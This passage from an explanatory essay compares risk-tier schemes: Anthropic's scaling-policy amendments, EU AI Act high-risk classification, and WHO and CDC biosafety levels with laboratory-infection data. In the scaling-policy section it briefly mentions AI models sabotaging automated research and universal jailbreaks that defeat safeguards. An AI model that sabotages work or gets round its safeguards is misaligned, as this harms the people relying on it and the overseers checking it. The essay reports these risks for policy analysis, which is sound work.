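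The amendment of May 2025 looks worse. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was supposed to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. The change left the threshold where it was but made the higher tier's requirements easier to meet, which can serve the same purpose as gaming.

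Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated research, it worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft. These arguments are reasonable, but an insider could also give many people access by posting a stolen model online.

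Karnofsky gives a reason that the changelog leaves out. He says that some people at the time believed ASL-3 would stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, and that meeting that expectation would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have been right about the threat and also needed a standard it could meet. This amendment comes closer to documented gaming than any of the company's others, but the evidence doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

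The 2026 changes concern a threshold that is hard to define. In February, version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and the April revision specified the pace of progress. The two differ because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. Suppose developers normally triple their compute and triple the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would then mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year.

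Anthropic's July revision excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The company's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is a weaker sign of that. Both revisions rule out some readings under which a model might have crossed the threshold earlier. They may still be improvements, since a threshold should have only one reading.

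When a developer removes a threshold that its models may be close to crossing, the timing alone is weak evidence that it did so to avoid the threshold's requirements. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older, lower threshold for automating entry-level research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

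Outsiders can learn more by checking whether a change alters the result for an actual model. A company could help by publishing each new model's classification under both the old and new definitions for a year or so. The amendment hasn't yet exempted any model if the two classifications always match, but once they differ, the company has to defend the change as it applies to a specific model. For changes to safeguards, like the one in May 2025, the company could say whether it would have met the previous standard.

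Outside testers would help because, like the payroll records in France, they provide a second measurement that the company can't easily adjust. A mixed record of tightening and loosening is only partly reassuring, since a company could add strict thresholds that lie far ahead while relaxing the one it is about to reach.

### When a rival releases first

Some policies, including OpenAI's, allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) similarly said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk, on the grounds that lowering them would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

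The case for these clauses is that stopping alone may achieve little. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, a careful developer that withholds a similar one loses customers and influence without making the world much safer. But several developers can make the same argument. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a risk of 10, and each of five careful developers could relax its safeguards and add 2. Each would be right that its own contribution is small, but together they would double the risk.

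The clauses also give a company a reason to exaggerate how capable and how poorly protected its rivals' models are. METR's original proposal was meant to discourage companies from invoking them by requiring any company that did so to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that such an admission would cause much alarm now. He fears that other developers would instead learn that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

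Under version 3.4, by contrast, if Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must explain how they compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a better check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but the decision is still made inside the company.

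Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protections for highly capable models, and to delay its own models until it does. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make that case, or if Anthropic lacks the information to tell, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

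## Sorting uses of AI: the EU AI Act

Under a company's own safety policy, the developer both sets the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. The EU AI Act separates these jobs. Legislators wrote the lists of banned and high-risk uses, the provider classifies its system, and national authorities can check that classification afterwards.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by their intended use. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

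### The tests in order

A provider first asks whether its software is an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, exploiting vulnerabilities like age or disability, social scoring, and predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It has also banned "nudification" apps since December 2026. Some bans have exceptions. For example, employers may use AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, finds the word "prohibited" somewhat misleading because the exceptions are so wide. Most systems exempted from a ban fall into the high-risk tier.

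Article 6 defines that tier, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the two ways a system can fall into it. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

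The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies as high-risk by this route only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list, not just one of the areas. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but scoring only companies isn't. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering isn't engaged in law enforcement, so this use falls outside the law enforcement part of the list. The list is closed, although the Commission can amend it under conditions set by the Act.

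Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers also certify their own compliance for most systems listed in Annex III.

Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated output as artificial. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to identify their emotions.

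If a system meets none of these tests, the Act imposes no duties specific to it. The company behind it still has a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, and other laws, such as data protection law, also apply.

### Why the usual pyramid is misleading

Popular accounts draw the Act's four tiers as a pyramid, which suggests that every system sits on exactly one level. That works for the top, since nobody needs to classify a banned system any further, but the transparency duties form a separate test. A system can be high-risk and have transparency duties as well, or have either without the other. Four recruitment tools show the possible combinations:

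| Tool | High-risk duties | Disclosure duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks CVs | Yes | No |
| Video avatar that interviews applicants and scores their answers | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that only arranges interview times | No (exempt) | Yes |
| Converter that puts CVs into one file format | No (exempt) | No |

The label "limited risk" is also confusing, because it fits the legal duties attached to these systems better than the danger they pose. Wachter points to chatbots that have advised users to kill themselves and given dieting tips to people with eating disorders. Telling those users that they were talking to a machine would have met the transparency duty without making the advice any safer.

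### Two recruitment tools

Some recruitment software compares CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants. Article 5 doesn't ban this, though it probably would if the software also read emotions from applicants' faces. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

A recruiter's freedom to ignore the ranking doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. According to the European Commission, human involvement can't change what a system is for. A ranking that is the main input to a decision can push women or disabled applicants down the list even if a person makes the final choice. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if human involvement were enough to exempt a system.

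The exemption is in Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk tier if its purpose is one of the following:

- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
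- to prepare for an assessment that comes later.

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to qualify. The provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low, and a system can qualify even if some risk remains. The conditions are therefore another proxy for risk, based on how much a system contributes to a decision. They assume that a system with no real influence on a decision can't do much harm through it.

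The ranking tool meets none of these conditions, because scoring applicants is a central part of choosing between them. Even if it did, it would still be high-risk, because a system on the list that profiles people always is. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting who would be good at a job is clearly profiling.

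Another tool might convert every CV to the same file format and sort degrees into standard categories. It handles the same documents in the same hiring process, but the Commission's draft treats this as a preparatory task. It also doesn't profile applicants, because recording that someone has a master's degree involves no prediction or judgement about them.

Small changes could move the converter up a tier. If it began to mark documents as "useful" or "less useful", or to score how well each applicant fits the job, it would influence the decision. A provider also can't game the threshold by splitting a ranking system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules together influence who gets the job, the European Commission would treat them all, including the converter, as one high-risk system.

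The profiling rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. Software that checks a company's past hiring decisions for bias can be exempt if it uses anonymised data and does not influence current decisions. It loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that counts as profiling them.

Classification also depends on who the tool is for. A tool that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency falls within the listed use, but one that helps a jobseeker rank vacancies does not if only the jobseeker sees the results.

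However, the draft classifies some similar tools differently. It exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, calling this a narrow procedural task. A tool that finds profiles matching a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, is high-risk, even though a recruiter who entered the same criteria into both might get much the same list of names.

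Software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a human recruiter has already decided which skills and qualifications the job needs. If the software chooses them itself, it is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. A provider that sells one product with both settings would have to classify it by the more influential one.

### Who checks the provider's answer

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down what the system is for, why it is on the list, which condition exempts it, and why it does no profiling. The provider then registers the system in an EU database and can sell it without waiting for approval. Authorities can later ask for this written assessment, re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

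The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty, according to a legal briefing titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), keeps the duty but requires less information. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

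Keeping the registration duty seems right. A provider's written assessment isn't public, so the database entry may be the only way for outsiders to learn that the provider has taken a system out of the high-risk tier. Authorities can start with the entries when looking for wrongly exempted systems, and employers can look up a tool before buying it. Dropping the duty would have spared each provider a form but made under-classification much harder to detect.

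The database has a large gap, though. Providers who accept that their system is on the Annex III list have to register it, even if they claim it is exempt from high-risk status. Providers who decide their system isn't on the list at all are making a broader claim, but they don't have to register it or document an exemption.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. Legislators thought the old definition of a "safety component" was too unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only adds convenience, improves performance or assists the user doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors closing on someone would have a safety function, while AI that only shortens waiting times wouldn't. The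 provider determines the purpose here too, so how companies describe their own products now matters more.

The Commission's guidelines are still drafts, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that consultation on the drafts ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need good reasons.

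### How often the answer is unclear

The best-known attempt to measure how well the categories work predates the final law. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 business systems under draft versions of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

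These figures don't show how common high-risk AI is in Europe. The sample covered ordinary business functions, such as human resources and marketing, and wasn't a random selection of systems on the market. appliedAI also works with companies that would benefit from clearer or lighter rules, which is a reason to check its judgements, though not to dismiss them.

The study measured how often classification was unclear, not how often it was wrong, since no authority had ruled on the systems. But unclear cases could lead to many errors. Suppose that 100 systems divide as appliedAI's did, and that half of the 40 unclear ones are high-risk, making 38 high-risk systems in total. If providers treated every unclear system as low-risk, 20 of those 38 would end up in the lower tier, an under-classification rate of 53%. If they treated every unclear system as high-risk, 20 of the 62 low-risk systems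 would be subject to duties meant for high-risk ones, an over-classification rate of 32%. Real providers would fall between these cases, probably nearer the first when compliance is expensive.

The unclear share should be smaller now. The final Act includes the Article 6(3) exemption, and the Commission's draft chapter on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, with worked examples for each area. The chapter would make many of the recruitment cases easy to settle. Its length also suggests how much the short list in the law left open.

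Sorting costs money even when the provider gets it right. AiActs' *EU AI Act Compliance & Risk Assessment Tool* estimates that a legal audit costs €10,000 to €50,000, though AiActs sells an automated alternative and so has a reason to give a high estimate. Even at the lower figure, a start-up could easily pay more to confirm that a CV converter is exempt than to meet any duty that follows from the exemption.

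### Too broad or too narrow?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act isn't really based on risk. The Act gives criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, yet no official document shows how legislators applied them to choose the original entries. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added further uses with little explanation. Ebers considers the categories a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

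Ebers thinks the Act classifies too many systems as high-risk. A program that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text can fall under Annex III because of where somebody uses it, and the provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. The Act also makes little distinction between predictable software that follows fixed logic and machine-learning systems that are harder to control. It considers mainly harms, though an opaque medical system might diagnose patients more accurately than a transparent one. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer weigh that benefit against the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

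Wachter, by contrast, thinks the high-risk list leaves out important uses, including recommender systems, AI in the media, pricing algorithms, most of finance and most types of insurance. She calls Article 6(3) an "assessment-based loophole" with vague and far-reaching conditions. She would have preferred to keep a clear rule like the one in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which made every system with a listed use high-risk by default. The European Parliament's legal office also criticised the exemption before it became law.

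Her larger worry is that providers assess their own systems more than once. They decide whether their system is high-risk, and for most uses on the Annex III list they also certify that it meets the requirements. Industry representatives dominate the groups that write the technical standards behind those requirements. Authorities can demand the paperwork, but they may not have the staff to test many of the claims in it.

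Ebers worries mostly about over-classification and Wachter mostly about under-classification, but they disagree less than this suggests, because a list can easily make both mistakes with different systems. Ebers also finds gaps, such as some health care AI that largely escapes the rules because it isn't legally a medical device, even though it can affect patients' bodies and minds. Neither critic has measured how many systems the Act puts in the wrong tier.

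Ebers and Wachter propose opposing remedies. Ebers wants classification to depend more on evidence about concrete risks and less on membership of a predefined group, while Wachter wants providers to have fewer opportunities to argue about their own case. If providers carried out the case-by-case assessments that Ebers favours, they would have more room to reach convenient conclusions. Giving the assessments to an outside body would weaken Wachter's objection, but that body would need enough experts to examine a very large number of systems.

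The best argument for a fixed list is that it gives companies legal certainty. A company planning a CV-ranking tool can find out before writing any code that the tool will count as high-risk, and the answer should be the same in all 27 member states. It doesn't need to estimate how many applicants the tool might treat unfairly, which would be nearly impossible before anyone has used it. A list also makes the authorities' work simpler, because they can compare a product's advertising and instructions with the listed uses instead of arguing with the provider about how likely the product is to cause harm.

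This defence is strong for the ranking tool and much weaker for the searchable CV database. A fixed list provides little certainty when its entries are broad, as appliedAI's 40% suggests. In such cases the guidelines probably help more than a longer list would. They can be wrong about a particular tool, but the Commission can correct an example in them more easily than legislators can rewrite the Act.

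Lists also go out of date, so the Act provides for a yearly review of Annex III and lets the Commission add, change or remove entries and change the conditions for exemption. The Commission could use these powers to fill some of the gaps Wachter identifies and partly meet Ebers's demand for evidence, without a new law. Each change would reduce the certainty that justified the list, so the Commission has reason to make changes only when the evidence is fairly good.

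Ebers has a deeper objection that better evidence wouldn't answer. Part of the Act's purpose is to protect fundamental rights, and he argues that rights don't fit on a scale from low to high risk. An employer that rejects someone because of her sex violates her rights, whether or not the software involved is high-risk. The Act's tiers can therefore add to discrimination and data-protection law but can't replace it.

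### Which duties apply now

By December 2026 the Act applied only in part:

| Duties | In force from | Original date, if postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Most banned practices | 2 February 2025 | |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

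The Omnibus postponed the high-risk dates because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess the systems. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements before the guidance on how to meet them was finished. The Commission had wanted the requirements to start when these preparations were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates make planning easier, but they could arrive before the standards do, which would create strong pressure for another delay.

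William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Commission published the detailed guidance industry had been requesting just as the deadlines were postponed by sixteen and twelve months. A provider can now find out fairly precisely which tier its system will be in, but the duties for that tier do not apply yet.

The difference between the tiers has no practical effect yet on the two recruitment tools. A company can sell either tool today without the risk management, documentation or human oversight that the Act will require for the ranking tool, but not the converter, from December 2027. Data-protection and discrimination law already apply to both.

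The delay may also reduce the number of systems covered by the high-risk tier when its rules take effect. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, according to the European Commission. A provider of a private recruitment tool could therefore benefit from launching before the cut-off and then avoiding major design changes. This would be legal, but some applicants would be assessed by older software with fewer safeguards.

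All this limits what anyone can conclude about the scheme so far. Its design is open to criticism, and the doubts about classification are real. But the high-risk tier, the subject of most of the argument, has no record of compliance or enforcement, and providers haven't yet had to claim exemptions under it. A low number of penalties before 2028 would not be evidence of whether providers classify their systems honestly.

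The database could supply much better evidence once it fills up. Authorities could draw a random sample of exempt systems and classify each one independently of the provider. If they checked 200 and found 30 in the wrong tier, the error rate among registered exemptions would be about 15%, give or take five percentage points. They would also need to search for systems that providers never registered, perhaps by comparing advertisements for recruitment software with the database, which would be harder but would probably find the worse cases.

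## Sorting laboratory work and biological data

The EU AI Act's high-risk tier has no track record yet, but laboratories have sorted their work by risk for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first biosafety manual in 1983, and early editions sorted pathogens into numbered groups and laboratories into numbered levels. WHO stopped using the levels as a starting point in its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) because too many laboratories were looking up a number instead of assessing their work. The United States still uses the levels.

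### The four levels and the four risk groups

Each biosafety level (BSL) keeps the requirements of the level below and adds more, according to the trade publication Lab Manager. Labster's *Summary of biosafety level* lists typical equipment:

| Level | Typical equipment |
|---|---|
| BSL-1 | An open bench |
| BSL-2 | Biological safety cabinets, lab coats, gloves, and face protection where needed |
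| BSL-3 | Safety cabinets, lab coats, gloves, overshoes and respiratory protection |
| BSL-4 | Safety cabinets and full-body suits with their own air supply |

A biological safety cabinet is an enclosed, ventilated workspace that filters the air leaving it. The higher levels also require building features such as elaborate ventilation and waste systems.

In WHO's classic definitions, risk group 1 pathogens are unlikely to make anyone ill. Group 2 pathogens can cause disease but are unlikely to be a serious hazard, and treatment exists. Group 3 pathogens usually cause serious disease but don't ordinarily spread between people, and treatment exists. Group 4 pathogens cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment.

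These definitions combine severity, contagion and treatability in one number, so some pathogens don't fit. Tuberculosis is serious, spreads between people through the air and is usually curable, so it matches neither group 3 nor group 4. National authorities have to decide which feature matters most, and they sometimes put the same pathogen in different groups.

A laboratory chooses a biosafety level by assessing both the pathogen and the planned work, including how much of the pathogen staff will handle, whether they will use needles, and whether the procedure could create aerosols (droplets or particles small enough to inhale). Many institutions have a biosafety committee that reviews this assessment. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* describes risk groups and biosafety levels as correlated but not equivalent. The correlation makes it tempting to skip the assessment and choose a level from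 the risk group alone.

### One pathogen, several precautions

WHO gives examples of work with a pathogen that spreads through the air, can infect people at a low dose and responds to treatment:

| Work | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a sample in which the pathogen is already dead | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Examining a sample under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
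| Growing the pathogen to see which antibiotics work | Medium | Core requirements and, for example, respiratory protection | Low |
| Growing small quantities to identify the strain | High | Core requirements and, for example, a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing large quantities for animal studies | High | Core requirements and, for example, a safety cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |

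The pathogen's risk group is the same in every row. A laboratory that chose precautions by risk group alone would treat all five kinds of work alike, so it would either over-protect the genetic test or under-protect the animal studies.

WHO (2021) noted that people used rapid COVID-19 tests outside laboratories, while laboratories that isolated the virus took much stronger precautions. Appropriate precautions also depend on location. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* gives the example of anthrax, which might reasonably call for different measures in a country where infected animal carcasses are common than in one where the disease is rare.

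WHO's ratings come from a three-by-three risk matrix, the kind of table that Cox criticised for putting risks in the wrong order. One limit of the matrix is that both of the last two rows are rated "high", although WHO suggests more protection for the larger quantity. WHO calls the matrix a simplified example and wants professional judgement to remain part of the process.

### Why WHO stopped starting from levels

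The main arguments for the change appeared in 2018, while WHO was still revising the manual. In *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues complained that people had come to treat risk groups and biosafety levels as the same thing. For example, people assumed that all work with a group 3 pathogen belonged in a BSL-3 laboratory, without properly assessing the risk. Laboratories typically handled Ebola virus only in high containment, whatever the procedure, and this may have led countries to build more of these expensive facilities than they needed.

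Technology had also changed laboratory work. The first manual came out in the year that scientists invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which can detect a pathogen's genetic material without growing the pathogen. PCR later replaced much riskier methods in routine diagnosis, but a rule based on the pathogen requires the same precautions even after a laboratory switches to a safer procedure.

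Kojima and colleagues thought the levels had led to spending on buildings at the expense of people. Ventilation and waste systems took priority over training, and laboratories often neglected running costs in their budgets. Most laboratories in poorer countries can't afford facilities with these systems without long-term outside support. Running one can also take money from less prominent laboratories, which may then have more accidents.

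Kojima and colleagues cited a survey by Wurtz and colleagues of infections in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories to show that people mattered more than buildings. They reported that human factors, such as misused protective equipment and poor training, caused most of the infections, rather than equipment malfunctions. But Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, wrote that most incidents in the same survey involved failures of infrastructure and equipment, with poor practice and inattention as the most probable causes. Four people, including Kojima and Blacksell, co-wrote both papers. Both descriptions could be true if careless work led to the equipment failures, but then the line between human and technical causes is less clear than the argument for the new manual suggests.

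Even if human error causes most of the infections that still occur, a laboratory's engineering may be preventing many others. Suppose that, without precautions, poor ventilation would infect 100 people a year and careless handling would infect 20. If good engineering prevents 95 of the ventilation cases, careless handling accounts for 20 of the remaining 25 infections, or 80%. Yet the engineering has prevented 95 infections, while perfect training could prevent at most 20. A high share of human error is therefore a good reason to spend additional money on training, but not to remove the ventilation.

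Kojima and colleagues avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. They say there is no evidence that complex containment makes work safer in routine diagnosis, or in research that doesn't involve large volumes or high concentrations of infectious material. That seems plausible, but a lack of evidence means less in a field with little research. Pandora Report's *Federal funding for biosafety research is critically needed* (2024) argues that the United States lacks data because it invests too little in the science of biosafety.

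### What WHO put in place of levels

WHO's new scheme begins with core requirements for every laboratory that handles biological agents, even where the risk is minimal. They cover training, waste, protective equipment, emergency plans and room design, and basic habits such as washing hands and never eating in the laboratory. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) confirms that the core design features belong in all laboratories. WHO expects these requirements to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.

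If the assessment shows that the core requirements would leave too much risk, the laboratory adds heightened control measures suited to the danger. For example, a procedure that creates aerosols needs a way to capture them. Under the old approach, moving up a level could mean adopting a whole package of measures, including some unrelated to the danger.

Maximum containment is for a very small amount of work that could have catastrophic consequences, such as research on a pathogen that no longer exists outside laboratories. WHO has no standard set of requirements that covers every case. It wants experienced international experts to consider each case individually, normally with the government involved.

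WHO still has three tiers, but it sorts planned work instead of pathogens, and laboratories in the middle tier choose individual measures instead of adopting a fixed set. Kojima and colleagues intended the result to be more continuous than the four biosafety levels. The classification can also change while the pathogen stays the same. For example, an experiment may need more protection after an experienced technician leaves. WHO recommends reviewing the assessment about once a year, and also after an accident or a change in staff, equipment or procedures.

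When a pathogen is unknown, there may be too little information to assess the risk fully. In these cases, WHO advises laboratories to handle all specimens as potentially infectious, much as hospitals do with every patient's blood.

Under the new approach, each organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of national law. WHO warns against accepting more risk to avoid paying for safeguards and says work should not proceed without the necessary resources. A laboratory under pressure to produce results might still judge its risks acceptable, and outsiders would find that judgement harder to challenge than a missing safety cabinet.

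Blacksell and colleagues support the risk-based approach but acknowledge practical problems. People resist change, don't know the methods and differ in how much risk they tolerate. Laboratories with poorly trained staff are the most likely to make mistakes, and they are also likely to assess their own work badly.

### The case for keeping levels

The American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, came out in the same year as WHO's and kept the four levels. Both manuals call for a risk assessment, though, and the American one calls for it before a laboratory chooses its level. Simply copying the number from the risk group misuses the American system too.

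Numbered biosafety levels have practical advantages. An architect can design a BSL-3 laboratory without knowing every experiment that will take place there, and an inspector can compare the finished building with a published list of requirements. A visiting scientist knows roughly what to expect. Where nobody has much experience of risk assessment, a standard package of measures might be safer than one chosen by the laboratory's manager.

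Kojima and colleagues accept that risk groups can help national regulators. WHO's manual still includes them as one of three ways a government can organise its rules, alongside lists of regulated pathogens and rules for particular kinds of work. But WHO warns countries against borrowing each other's classifications because local conditions differ.

Strict requirements may also reduce infections by limiting how many people can do the work. Blacksell and colleagues suggest this is one reason laboratories report fewer infections with group 3 and 4 pathogens. Few institutions can afford the facilities, so fewer people come into contact with the pathogens. The expense that Kojima and colleagues criticise may provide some protection, although it also keeps poorer countries from doing useful work.

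A high biosafety level does not guarantee good oversight. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that a boom in building BSL-4 laboratories had apparently not led to stronger oversight. Only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had comprehensive laws on dual-use research, meaning research that could do serious harm if misused.

The United States has no single biosafety law either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, enforceable federal penalties apply only under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins. A mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance covers other work. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, proposed a policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to replace guidelines that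 apply to genetic engineering. According to CITI Program, a research training provider, the policy would extend NIH's oversight to other biohazards and introduce risk-based review categories. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

Biosafety levels require money for buildings, while WHO's local risk assessment requires people who can judge risk well, so the choice between them depends partly on which of these a country lacks. WHO designed its approach to be affordable in poorer countries, but some of them lack trained assessors as well as money. Those countries would probably benefit most from the core requirements, which need less money and fewer trained assessors.

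### Laboratory infections and missing figures

If higher levels protect people better, BSL-3 laboratories should have fewer infections than BSL-2 laboratories doing the same work. The available data don't allow that comparison.

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, infection databases and other public reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, from 51 different pathogens, and eight of them died. The review sorts these infections by the pathogen's risk group:

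| Risk group of the pathogen | Infections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 81.2% |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 39 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.0% |
| None assigned | 4 | 1.3% |

Reading this as a comparison of BSL-2 with BSL-3 would be the mistake WHO complained about, because a laboratory can work with a group 3 pathogen at BSL-2 if the procedure is safe enough.

One *Salmonella* outbreak also has a large effect on the totals. It infected 109 people across 38 American states, mostly students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones, but also some family members. Without it, group 2 pathogens account for 142 of 200 infections, or 71%.

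Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, 7% to needlestick injuries and 7% to spills. "Procedural error" includes poor technique, unsuitable protective equipment and inadequate training, which is often the employer's fault. More training might not prevent all of these errors. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience.

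Of the 16 pathogen escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found, however, 12 involved group 3 pathogens. At a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, the use of expired disinfectant led to 10,528 infections with *Brucella* bacteria, 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in the review. A safety programme based only on the number of accidents would concentrate on group 2 pathogens and could miss the rare escape that causes most of the harm.

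Some reports do record the laboratory's biosafety level. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes infections with the SARS virus at BSL-3 laboratories in Singapore and China and at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. These cases show that infections can happen even at the highest level, but they don't establish how often they happen.

Calculating an infection rate requires a denominator, such as the number of workers or the hours they work. Suppose that BSL-2 laboratories report 80 infections among 800,000 workers and BSL-3 laboratories report 10 among 20,000. BSL-2 has eight times as many infections, but a BSL-3 worker is five times as likely to be infected. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be higher at either level.

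The real figures are incomplete. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the official number of BSL-3 facilities worldwide is unknown, although the United States alone had 1,362 in 2008. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories reported 11 infections under a scheme for especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2010, 10,639 workers had approved access to these. If the workforce stayed about the same size throughout, the rate was roughly 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers a year. It would be useful to compare this with an equally reliable rate for ordinary laboratories.

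Even the infection counts are incomplete, because no formal worldwide reporting system exists. Blacksell and colleagues think their total could be only a small fraction of the true number, and that serious cases may be more likely to be reported. A technician who catches tuberculosis or COVID-19 during an outbreak may not know whether the infection came from work. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects differences in reporting as much as differences in safety. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also concludes that no existing list of such events is complete, partly because the underlying studies rely on people reporting their own accidents.

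*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review by some of the same researchers. It covered only about three more years, so a wider search probably explains much of the increase.

The infection data therefore give some support for better training and more care with ordinary pathogens, but they can't show whether biosafety levels work. To find out, a regulator would have to record every infection, along with the laboratory's level, the procedure and the number of people who do it. It would also have to persuade laboratories that reporting an accident won't ruin them.

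### Levels for biological data

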